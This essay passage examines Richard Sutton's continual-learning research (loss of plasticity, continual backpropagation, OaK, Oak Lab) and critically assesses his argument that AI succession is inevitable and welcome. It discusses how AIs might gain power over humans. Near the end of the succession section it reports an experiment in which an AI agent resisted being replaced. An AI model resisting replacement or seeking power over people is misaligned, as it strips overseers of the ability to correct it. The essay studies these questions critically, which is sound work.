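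The main evidence on plasticity comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* by six researchers at the University of Alberta, including Sutton. They made a long series of small tasks from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each task used two of 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses. The network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, was tested on 200 new images, and then started on another pair. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

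On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, a very simple kind with no useful depth. This decline appeared across a wide range of settings, with results averaged over 30 runs. Forgetting can't explain it, because the researchers never tested the networks on old pairs.

A second experiment was closer to what a company might do with a real product. A larger network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old ones. At each stage the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it lowered accuracy, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

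The most dramatic failure was in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-shaped robot had to walk forwards as fast and as efficiently as it could. It learned with PPO, an algorithm that developers have also used to tune language models with human ratings. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, it improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every time.

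The second result occurred even though the floor had not changed, because an agent's data depends on what the agent does. An ant that walks differently senses different things, so it has to keep learning from changing data even in a fixed world.

Dohare and colleagues also found that many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning almost never active, and that others had become near copies of each other. The weights had often grown large. Several popular techniques for improving training made the problem worse.

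The researchers also tested whether a bigger network would avoid the loss of plasticity. In an experiment that needed less computation, they used images of handwritten digits and scrambled the pixels in a new way for each task. They tried networks with 100 to 10,000 units in each layer. The small networks lost the most plasticity, but the largest also lost some over 150 tasks.

None of these experiments involved a large language model. The researchers explain that a systematic study takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training one network, and training a single language model already costs millions of dollars. They also note that the problem may not appear when there are few tasks. Their results are strong evidence that standard methods fail if learning goes on long enough, but a company that updates a model ten times might never encounter the problem.

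### Continual backpropagation

Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, so that the training algorithm can adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. The weights start out random. This gives the network a varied stock of units to work with, and long training uses that variety up. Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps putting some back. After each ordinary update, it does the following in every layer between the input and the output:

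1. It scores each unit by how much the unit contributes to the next layer.
2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge. In the ImageNet experiment a unit was safe for its first 100 updates, and in the 100-category experiment for its first 1,000.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the remaining units to a running count of replacements due. With 512 units and a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000, the count rises by about 0.005 per update, which means one replacement every 200 updates or so.
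4. When a replacement is due, it takes the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit can't disturb what the network already does until training finds a use for it.

The score, u, is a running average:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, and the sum is over the absolute values of its outgoing weights. Suppose a unit has a score of 0.10, an output of 0.5 and two outgoing weights, 0.2 and −0.1. Its current contribution is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so its score rises slightly, to 0.1005. A unit that never fires contributes nothing, and its score shrinks by 1% with every update until the algorithm replaces it.

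On the ImageNet tasks, the method did better than every alternative the researchers tried. In the 100-category experiment, it removed the handicap and left almost no dead units, and the network finished with 76% accuracy. When the researchers added a small penalty on large weights to the method, the ant on the unchanging floor kept improving for all 50 million steps.

According to the paper's abstract, only algorithms that keep injecting diversity can maintain plasticity indefinitely. But on the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights alone kept a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, without adding randomness. The penalty worked less well for the ant, because the weights became so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking.

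There may be other cures too. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep *linear* networks don't lose plasticity, and it tries to make ordinary networks behave more like them. Researchers have not settled on a cause either. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations based on dormant units, the curvature of the error that training tries to reduce, and a "spectral collapse".

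Continual backpropagation is a remedy for lost plasticity, and these experiments did not test whether it also reduces forgetting. Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" as well, but his proposed cure also includes a separate step size (the α in the commuter's update) for every weight. If the algorithm learns that a weight holds something reliable, it gives that weight a tiny step size, so new examples barely change the weight. Javed concedes that developers couldn't apply this to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from the start, so that it learned its step sizes along with everything else.

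Two of the three main demonstrations used networks that only label pictures. Those networks had no goals and took no actions, yet they lost plasticity, and the remedy worked on them. A purely predictive system could therefore learn continually. If continual learning needs an agent, it must be because something has to decide what to learn next.

### The Alberta Plan and OaK

That decision is central to Sutton's research programme. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out twelve steps towards an agent that learns from ordinary experience, and expected the plan to cover the next five to ten years. Their rule of temporal uniformity requires the agent to run the same algorithms on every time step, so if it learns or plans at all, it always does so, with no special training period. They accept that there may be reasons to break the rule, but want researchers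 to notice when they break it.

The first two steps cover the simplest form of continual learning, in which a system receives examples with the right answers attached. Step 1 includes learning a separate step size for each weight, and step 2 adds constructing new features. A feature is a number that summarises something about the agent's situation, such as how close it is to a wall. Sutton now considers step 2 almost the most important, because it would make the others possible. Steps 3 to 6 extend the methods to predicting a stream of experience and choosing actions. Steps 7 to 9 add a world model and planning. Steps 10 and 11 let the agent form its own abstractions, and step 12 uses the resulting agent to amplify the intelligence of another agent, possibly a person.

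Step 11 was a design called Oak. By 2025 Sutton had made it the centre of his lectures, under the name OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Sutton, Precup and Singh gave picking up an object and going to lunch as examples in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999).

Options make planning manageable. Suppose the commuter's walk takes ten minutes and she can choose among three directions every second. That makes 3⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to search. If she treats "through the park" and "along the high street" as single options, she has only two to compare.

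Programmers could write such options by hand, but Sutton wants the agent to discover them. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives his summary of the design, in which every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent builds abstractions in a five-part cycle. Sutton's favourite illustration is a video of a baby playing with toys, and the cycle is easiest to follow with a baby and a rattle:

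1. **Feature.** From simpler features, the agent constructs a new one, such as "the rattle is making its noise".
2. **Subproblem.** It sets itself the task of making that feature high. The ordinary reward still counts, so hitting itself on the head is a poor solution.
3. **Option.** By trial and error it learns a way of doing this, which is to reach, grasp and shake until the noise comes.
4. **Model.** It learns what the option leads to, including the situation it ends in and the reward it collects on the way.
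5. **Planning.** It can now imagine using the rattle as a single step in something longer, such as getting a parent's attention.

The agent also tracks how useful each feature, option and model has been, and replaces the ones it never uses, much as continual backpropagation replaces idle units. New features can build on old ones, so the abstractions should get higher over time. Sutton told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that a baby gets bored and moves on when it has nothing more to learn from a toy. He suggested giving agents an internal reward for making progress in learning.

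OaK provides a real argument for agents. A network that labels pictures learns from whatever people show it, while an OaK agent would choose its own subproblems and act to get the experience it needed to solve them. This also matters for control, because developers would set the overall reward but the agent would set the subproblems. Sutton's aim is that nobody should have to build those subproblems in.

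The table shows how much of this exists, according to Sutton and colleagues' 2022 assessment and Sutton's May 2026 talk at MIT, as reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

| Part of OaK | State of the research |
|---|---|
| Learning a policy and value functions | The best-understood part, though standard methods can fail over long runs |
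| Reliable continual learning in deep networks | Does not exist yet, though partial remedies do |
| Building new features from old ones | Unsolved |
| Options | Defined since 1999; finding useful ones automatically is still a research problem |
| Models of options | Clear in concept, but difficult and little explored as of 2022 |
| Planning | Works in well-understood cases; no effective general method as of 2022 |
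| A complete, large-scale OaK agent | Does not exist |

Discussing the last row, Sutton told the MIT audience that he had no large-scale examples to show, mainly because reliable continual learning was lacking. According to the blogger galtay's notes on an earlier version of the talk, Sutton graded the parts himself, and one of his grades was "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

He is sometimes too hard on the field. In the podcast he said that no system had learned a model and then planned with it, though he suspected that someone would find a counterexample, and MuZero is one. Javed made the more defensible claim that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself. MuZero is consistent with that claim, because its search still advanced one move at a time.

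### Oak Lab and the 20-watt goal

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. In his announcement, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed a thorough reworking, as Constantin reported. The company says on its website that its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026). Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (roughly, weights) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

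Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology. Holding a trillion parameters in today's computer memory would probably take more than 20 watts, even before the agent did any learning or planning. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years.

Sutton defended the goal with a calculation. If energy efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that will need 20 watts in 2036 would need 2,000 watts today. The arithmetic is right for ten years, but the gain over five years is only about tenfold, so an agent that is to need 20 watts by then would have to run on 200 watts today. The calculation also depends on energy efficiency improving as steadily as computing power did in the past. Sutton told 金 that much of the waste comes from moving data between memory and processor, and that hardware that left the data in place could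 save a great deal of energy.

The founders think large companies will not try this, because a new approach would perform worse before it performed better and those companies have products to protect. That may be true, but it also means outsiders will have little to judge Oak Lab by for some time. The energy goal is separate from the scientific claim, since an agent that never stopped learning would matter just as much if it needed 20 kilowatts.

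Robots pose a more practical problem, because trial and error breaks them. Openmind, Sutton's non-profit research institute, is working with a company in Beijing on what he calls a robot kindergarten, where sturdier machines could experiment for months instead of days.

Sutton's own timetable is cautious. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he gave a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040 (金, *经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, 2026). Four years earlier, an announcement of one of his lectures had called such an understanding "imminent" (Czech Technical University, *Richard Sutton presents 49th Prague Computer Science Seminar*, 2022). His forecast is about scientific understanding, and people often build things before they understand them, so he could be right even if AI systems surpassed people at most work long before 2040.

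### Whether context, memory and retraining are enough

The rival answer is that a system can keep learning even if its weights stay fixed most of the time. Huang and her co-host, Alfred Lin, pressed this view on Sutton and Javed. As Huang and Lin see it, the weights hold the skills everyone needs, and anything specific to one user goes into the context, the text a model can read while it works. Developers then retrain the weights from time to time.

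Suppose a lawyer tells an AI assistant that her firm cites cases in an unusual way. The assistant saves a note, and the software adds it to the context the next time she asks for a draft. The assistant now behaves differently because of what she told it, even though its weights have not changed. If learning means adaptation, as Abel and colleagues proposed, this seems to count. This kind of adaptation also answers part of the big world argument, since in the example of the curve, a frozen system could store many lines and use the context to pick one.

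Javed replies that the context changes only the model's state. Training has already fixed how the model responds to any state, so on his view it is applying old learning to new input. He gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. A note explaining what had gone wrong would not have helped them much, because they had to rebuild a skill.

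Notes are good at carrying facts and instructions, which make up much of what a new employee has to learn. They are probably much worse at carrying skills that take long practice. How far a frozen model can get therefore depends on how much of the world's work needs new skills of that kind, rather than new facts combined with skills the model already has. The two sides seem to differ on this question, and neither the big world hypothesis nor experiments on small image networks can settle it.

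Retraining can add new skills, and companies already do it. According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to absorb a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together. That avoids forgetting and loss of plasticity, but for a large language model it costs millions of dollars each time. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a cheaper method. It collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the weights in one batch. Javed accepts this as a real case of continual learning but objects that it is inefficient and serves the average user. He would like to teach his own copy of a model something that nobody else wants.

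Developers of language models have their own reasons to want models that learn from use. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Malde observed that models now exhaust new benchmarks in months instead of years. The remaining tasks can take from four hours to several days and are expensive to build, while ordinary use of a model constantly produces examples. So both sides expect AI to learn after release, but they disagree about whether each copy must learn separately and continuously or whether periodic updates shared by all copies are enough. Periodic updates look sufficient for knowledge that changes slowly, such as a programming language, but not for a particular robot with a worn joint.

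Sutton himself brought up another advantage of freezing. He said a language model's knowledge stays correct because people check it during training and then freeze the weights. Testers can therefore examine the same model that the public will use. An agent that changed its weights every second would have no final version to examine, and would have to keep its own knowledge correct. Sutton said Oak Lab's biggest ambition is a mind that can do this without "drifting off into crazy land".

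## 2023 to 2026: Sutton's argument for accepting AI succession

Agents like the ones Sutton wants to build would be hard to control, and he doesn't think people should expect to control them forever. Since 2023 he has argued in public that AI succession is coming and that people should feel good about it.

Sutton set out his argument for accepting AI succession in two talks in the summer of 2023, both listed on the blog fishpoint. On 21 June he spoke in Toronto about AI alignment, the attempt to make the goals of AI systems match what people want. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who has the authority to choose them. He suggested treating some AI systems, though not self-driving vehicles, more like citizens than tools. He thought it would be wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves,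 and that they might one day assert themselves as our "successors" anyway.

On 7 July, Sutton gave a talk called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. According to Clark's (2023) summary in *Import AI 340*, Sutton argued that humanity will create machines that surpass it and then replace it as the main force behind progress. He expected a "comfortable retirement" for our species if people manage the transition carefully, and he did not predict that the machines would kill anyone.

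His remarks since then have not been fully consistent. In Singapore in June 2025, he predicted that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create and would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Three months later he allowed that the results might be bad. When an investor asked him in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant if his company succeeded, he answered "I don't think that's true at all" and said the world would become more interesting for them (Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*). His most careful statement is the one he gave Patel in September 2025, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, so it is the fairest to test.

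### The four steps

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument. He used the same steps in a speech in Shanghai that month, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people have no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
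4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to digital intelligence or to augmented humans. Including augmented humans makes the conclusion much easier to accept, because succession then covers both a world run by our great-grandchildren with AI implants and one in which machines have pushed humans aside. Many people who dread one of these futures would be content with the other.

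Sutton calls the four steps "clear and sure to happen". Each step must be nearly certain for the conclusion to be inevitable, because the doubts add up. Someone who is 90% confident of each step, given the ones before it, should be about 66% confident of the conclusion (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66), which is high enough to plan for but too low to call succession inevitable.

**No consensus.** The world has no common government, but people don't have to agree about everything to forbid one thing. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty for phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though they agree on very little else. A defender of Sutton could answer that this was an easy case, because substitutes existed and cheating gained a country little, whereas a country that secretly built a superintelligent AI might gain a great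 deal. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Only nine countries have them, fewer than many people once feared, but several built them after the main treaty against their spread took effect.

So there are good reasons to doubt that an agreement on AI would last forever, but much weaker reasons to think it couldn't last for decades. The four steps of Sutton's argument include no dates, so they are consistent with a delay of fifty years, which would matter enormously to nearly everyone now alive.

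How easily countries could enforce an agreement depends on the resources the AI needs. If a superintelligent system needs a data centre that only a few countries can afford, those countries can monitor each other. If it runs on 20 watts, as Oak Lab hopes, enforcement would be nearly impossible. Sutton's research, if it succeeded, would therefore help make his own premise true. His politics would also help, since he told the Singapore audience to "resist the calls for centralised control".

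**Understanding intelligence, and going beyond it.** These two steps are easier to accept. Human brains prove that matter can be intelligent, and nobody has found a reason why researchers couldn't eventually explain how. Human level doesn't look like a natural stopping point either. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players, and nothing in its training method would have stopped it at their level.

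Researchers could decide to stop, and Barto doubts that the goal is worth pursuing. "I don't see the utility of making human-level intelligence a goal," he told an IBM writer (Brodsky, in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*), adding that trying to understand human intelligence is a different aim. But a decision by some researchers wouldn't bind the others, so this objection still depends on whether people can agree.

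Researchers might also build superhuman systems before they understand intelligence, reversing the order Sutton describes. His conclusion would still hold, because a system can take over work and decisions even if no one can explain it. But his optimism would be harder to justify, for reasons given below.

**Power follows intelligence.** This is the least secure step. The evidence for it is humans' position among the animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, yet their survival depends mostly on what people decide to do with forests. The pattern is much weaker among humans. The cleverest people seldom govern, and laws, inherited wealth and armies help people keep power they could not win in an open test of ability. Sutton could reply that the differences among people are small compared with the gap he has in mind between people and AI, and that he claims only that power follows intelligence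 over time.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the stage with Sutton in Toronto, objected to equating intelligence with dominance. Rifat reports him saying that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. People did, however, hunt the moa, a giant flightless bird of New Zealand, to extinction within a few centuries of arriving there, for food rather than out of hostility. In any case, Sutton's step requires only that the less intelligent lose power, which can happen without extermination.

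Sutton defines intelligence as being good at achieving goals, and this step depends heavily on that definition. Money, energy and influence help with almost any goal, so agents that are very intelligent in this sense will tend to acquire them. But the reasoning applies only to systems that have their own goals and the freedom to pursue them. A system could predict the weather better than any human without having any goal that money or energy would serve. Bengio's proposal for AI without goals therefore bears on this step more than on the other three.

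Sutton's argument makes some kind of succession likely if people keep building capable agents and nobody organises to prevent it. That conclusion is serious, but Sutton presents it as certain when it depends on both conditions.

### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

Someone could accept the forecast without welcoming it. In the abstract of his UCLA talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) moves quickly from accepting it to welcoming it. He writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. He made a fuller case to Patel, offering several reasons for thinking positively about succession.

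One of Sutton's arguments is that people have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building an intelligent machine would mean that they had succeeded. That is a good reason to be proud of the science, but not of whatever the machine does next, just as physicists could be proud of understanding the atomic nucleus and still regret the bomb.

**Replication and design.** Sutton also argues for succession from what he calls the point of view of the universe. He divides its history into four great stages: dust, stars, planets that can give rise to life, and now designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which means they can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Two people can have a child without knowing anything about neurons. A designer who understands a mind can change it deliberately, and much faster than evolution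 could. The new minds will then design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud to have started this.

Sutton's description of what might happen is interesting and may well be right, but it doesn't show that the new stage is better. A change isn't progress just because it comes later. For example, in about five billion years the sun will swell into a red giant and probably swallow the Earth.

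The description also depends on designers understanding what they are making. Today's developers choose a network's structure and training method, but they can't explain most of what the trained network does. If AI systems surpass people while that is still true, succession would happen without the understanding that is supposed to make it admirable. Patel raised a related worry about power passing very quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

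Sutton's remarks about copying are also hard to reconcile. He told Patel that the AIs of the future may not be replicated at all, but he told Sequoia Capital that he expects robots to start as copies of experienced ones. Digital minds would then be the best replicators ever. He could answer that he is distinguishing between copying with and without understanding. But evolution can also act on copies that understand how they work. If some digital minds make more copies of themselves than others do, their traits will spread, whatever their first designers intended.

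Sutton says people can choose to see AIs as their children and celebrate what they achieve, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. He finds it odd that this feels like a choice when people hold such strong views about it. He made the comparison more sharply to the writer David A. Price, asking whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length from Price's October 2025 essay for the *Wall Street Journal*.

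Patel answered that kinship guarantees nothing. Nazis were human, and if we learned that the next generation would be Nazis, we would not want to hand them power. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over who controls nation states or atom bombs anyway, and that attitudes to succession depend a lot on how people feel about change. Neither point answers Patel's objection, because he had granted for the sake of argument that AIs are part of the family and was asking what kind of people they would turn out to be.

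The comparison with children also supports guiding and restraining AI. Parents spend years teaching a child not to lie or hurt people, and if the child grows up to be violent, the law restrains them. Patel wanted something similar for AI: good general values, such as honesty and a refusal to pursue harmful goals, rather than a plan for the next hundred years. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but pointed out that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton then partly accepted teaching AI general principles.

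In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers what would make an AI successor worth having. He asks whether the AIs would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would care about things like art. He expects any mind with goals to study physics, because physics is useful, but he doesn't expect every such mind to make music. Sutton's research partly addresses individuality. He expects "many minds" built to a single design, and Javed adds that they will learn different things because they have different experiences. Seeing AIs as offspring doesn't settle whether they would be conscious or care about art. If they feel nothing, it is unclear that the achievements we celebrated would belong to anyone.

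**Humanity's record.** Sutton told Patel that people who think the current situation is good will be wary of change, and that he thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel replied that many Russians in the 1900s had good reason to want the tsar gone, but should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before supporting them.

Dissatisfaction with the present is a reason to gamble if most of the worlds that AI might bring about are better than this one, but even a bad present is worth protecting if most of them contain nothing that anyone would value. Sutton also said that humanity may be the best thing there has been so far, which is a reason to take some care about replacing it.

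Sutton's most quoted remark came when Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, that most species go extinct eventually, and that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "it would be OK". People who quote the remark without that condition make him sound more careless than he was, but the condition requires some standard for what makes a universe good. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* finds a contradiction in this view, because its supporters treat humanity as an expendable stepping-stone while assuming that conscious beings matter. Someone could avoid the contradiction by valuing consciousness in general and expecting machines to have more of it, but they would need evidence that machines will be conscious at all.

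### Cooperation without a central authority

Sutton's remaining reason is political. He thinks AI politics mirrors human politics, and that in both the danger is central control driven by fear. "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control," he said in Singapore, according to NUS News. He thinks authorities set up to control AI might abuse their power and become authoritarian, or obstruct everything. He calls cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and would rather have it decentralised, with many parties that have different goals dealing with each other because it benefits them.

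Sutton therefore thinks people should work on the AIs' surroundings more than on the AIs themselves. He expects machines, like people, not to cooperate if they grow up where cooperating isn't rational. His research institute, Openmind, makes all its results freely available, so that no country can control them.

The worry about central control is a good one, because a government with sole command of a superintelligent AI could be very hard to remove. People who fear AI most should take that seriously. But the worry doesn't favour succession in particular, since it could also lead someone to want power spread widely among humans, with AI as a tool in many hands. And some safety measures don't centralise control, such as a company testing its own model before selling it.

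Sutton relies on cooperation to keep the future friendly, but he also predicts that the most intelligent parties will gain power over everyone else. Cooperation among self-interested parties usually depends on each being able to hurt the other, or at least to walk away. A small calculation shows why.

Suppose two parties each earn 3 a year by cooperating. If one seizes what the other has, it gets 5 that year, but the victim retaliates and both earn only 1 a year from then on. Let each year count for 0.9 times as much as the one before, like γ in the commuter's update. Then:

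- Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30.
- Seizing is worth 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 14.

Cooperation is the better choice here, as Sutton hopes. But if one party becomes so strong that the other can't retaliate, the stronger party can take 5 every year. Seizing is then worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50, so the stronger party no longer has a reason to cooperate, even though its character hasn't changed.

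Sutton could reply that weak parties often do well in human societies because others enforce rules that protect them. The police can act against an adult who harms a child, for example, even though the child can't retaliate. AIs might enforce similar rules on one another. He could also reply that powerful agents might treat people well because they care about them. Both are possible, but the rules would protect humans only if the AIs enforcing them wanted humans protected. Both replies therefore depend on what the AIs value, which Sutton advises people not to concentrate on changing.

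Each side also has a theory about why the other holds its view. Sutton said in Shanghai that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay about how pro-succession ideas spread, proposes that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to any ideology that recasts their replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Both theories may be partly true, but people can believe true things for bad reasons, so we can't learn from either theory whether superintelligent agents would be dangerous.

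### Change that people can refuse

Towards the end of the interview, Sutton qualified his argument for accepting AI succession. He told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and that people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good.

It is hard for succession to be both "voluntary" and "inevitable". People accept a change voluntarily only if they could have refused it, and if enough people refused succession, it would not happen. One way to reconcile the two is to apply "voluntary" to each small decision. A company appoints an AI manager because it outperforms the human one, a patient chooses an implant, and a minister starts relying on an AI adviser. Nobody forces these choices, but after enough of them people no longer run very much. This is probably the most realistic route to the future that Sutton predicts. But a clerk who made none of these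 choices would also have to live with the outcome, as would people not yet born.

Sutton replies that ordinary people have never had much say. The Trajectory published a 2024 interview with him under the title *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. His description is largely fair, but it doesn't justify AI succession, because having had no say before isn't a form of consent. Anyone who resents having no influence over nuclear weapons has the same reason to resent having none over AI succession.

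Sutton's better argument is that humans aren't entitled to have everything their own way forever just because they were here first. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future should go as one person wants, since other people want different futures and they will end up fighting. He would rather people concentrated on their own lives and families, over which they have more control. This attitude is attractive, but it applies to AI developers too, because a laboratory that builds superintelligence also imposes a particular future on everyone else, most of whom never asked for it.

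Consent matters more if the change can't be undone. In *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagines that the successors' values contain a mistake. Correcting it might require doing something the AIs don't want, so humans would still need to be in control. The participant's example is an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent did not want to be replaced, even when told that the new model was better and had the same goals. If a system like that held power, nobody could replace it with an improved one.

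Decentralisation is a partial answer, since many AIs with different values might notice and correct each other's mistakes. But they would be less likely to catch a mistake they all shared, and AIs built to a single design may well share some. A slow, reversible transfer of power therefore looks much easier to defend than a fast, permanent one. Sutton's insistence on voluntary change seems to require the slow kind, though he might not put it that way.

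### Barto, Silver and the case for experience

Not all reinforcement learning researchers share Sutton's views on succession. When Sutton and Barto received the Turing Award in March 2025, Barto criticised AI companies, saying that "releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice" and comparing it to testing a bridge by having people use it (Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment*).

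The contrast between Sutton and Barto is easy to overstate. Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), published at the same time, reports that both men thought current fears about AI were overblown, though they expected upheaval as society adjusted. Sutton talked about introducing new "minds" into the world without biological evolution, while Barto talked about improving life and society, "assuming sufficient caution is taken". Barto's warning was about products already in use, and a person could agree with it while accepting all four of Sutton's steps.

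The two differ more clearly over what AI is for. Barto told Brodsky about robots that help people with disabilities and about better medical treatment. He called alignment "a non-trivial problem", hoped that reinforcement learning could get AI systems to adopt their users' values, and admitted he had no prescription for it. He also urged designers to specify rewards carefully, so that a system doesn't come up with something unexpected and harmful. In his account, the machines remain things that people build for human purposes, rather than fellow citizens or heirs.

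Silver does not appear to have endorsed succession in public. His name comes up in connection with it because he wrote the 2025 paper on experience with Sutton, who then gave a talk called *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*. Amii's description of the talk (2025) names Silver only as co-author of the paper, which discusses both the risks of autonomous agents and possible safeguards. Neither his silence nor his agreement with Sutton about how machines should learn shows whether he supports succession.

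Some supporters of this view did not get it from reinforcement learning. The economist Robin Hanson argues that we should think of AIs as our descendants, according to Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity*. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, years before Sutton's 2023 talks. Such people are probably few. Daniel Faggella, who organised a 2025 symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor" to humanity, told a dissenting guest there that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him (*The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox newsletter from 2026). The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that people with such beliefs are few but work in positions of great influence.

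The claim that AI must learn from experience does not commit anyone to succession. Sutton lists the two as separate points in the UCLA abstract, with decentralised cooperation as a third. His lecture at MIT in May 2026 set out the whole technical programme, and The Tech's report of it doesn't mention succession. An engineer could agree that only experience will take AI beyond human knowledge and still conclude that agents that learn this way need strict limits, or that nobody should build them yet.

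The technical claim does affect how likely succession is. If the most capable systems have to be agents that pursue goals and keep learning after release, then Sutton's step about power applies fully to them, and they will be harder to control than a frozen model. That could be as much a reason for alarm as for pride. Reinforcement learning theory can't settle which response is right, because it takes the reward as given and doesn't address which rewards are worth collecting or who should collect them.

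## April 2025: the argument of "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

The fullest statement of the technical case is "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a chapter that Silver and Sutton wrote for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence* and released in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported on it that month in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* The chapter is eight pages long and presents no new experiments. Apart from its reasoning, its main support is AlphaProof, a program that learned to prove theorems.

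Silver and Sutton predict that agents learning mostly from their own experience will surpass people in many fields. They also think that today's technology, given the right algorithms, is a strong enough foundation. Sutton sounded less sure of that when he announced Oak Lab fifteen months later.

### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. The human data that is worth training on is running out.
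2. A system that only imitates people can't go beyond what people know.
3. The data an agent gets from its own interactions improves as the agent does.

Silver and Sutton use "worthwhile data" to mean data that can still improve a strong system, which is far less than all the text on the internet. For example, a model that has mastered school algebra learns nothing from one more algebra textbook. They write that developers have used up most sources of worthwhile data or soon will, and that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". They cite no measurements for either claim, so in April 2025 this was a forecast by two well-placed researchers.

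The argument could hold even if that forecast were wrong, because of the premise about imitation. No amount of human writing contains a theorem that nobody has thought of.

But a system can beat every person it imitates. Suppose every radiologist reads a certain kind of scan correctly 70% of the time, and chance determines who misreads any particular scan. A model trained on their readings learns to give the right answer a probability of about 0.7. If it then always picks the most probable answer, it will be right nearly every time, because the individual mistakes average out. Mistakes that most radiologists share, such as ignoring a sign that nobody has yet connected with the disease, don't average out. So imitation does limit how well a system can perform, but that limit can be well above the best individual's performance.

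Silver and Sutton list theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs among the things existing human data can't capture. A theorem follows from axioms that people wrote down long ago, so a system could in principle derive it by reasoning alone. But researchers usually can't deduce from published work whether a new molecule damages the liver, so they have to test it. The premise that existing data can't capture new discoveries is therefore much more secure for drugs than for mathematics, although the paper's best evidence comes from mathematics.

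Self-play illustrates the premise about improving data most clearly, because the opponent improves along with the agent. A model can exhaust a fixed set of exercises, since it learns nothing more from a problem once it gets every attempt right. Silver and Sutton conclude that an improving agent will outgrow any static procedure for generating data.

However, an agent's own data keeps getting better only if the agent explores well and stays able to learn. A commuter who never explores keeps getting the same data, and Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant lost the ability to walk while learning only from its own experience.

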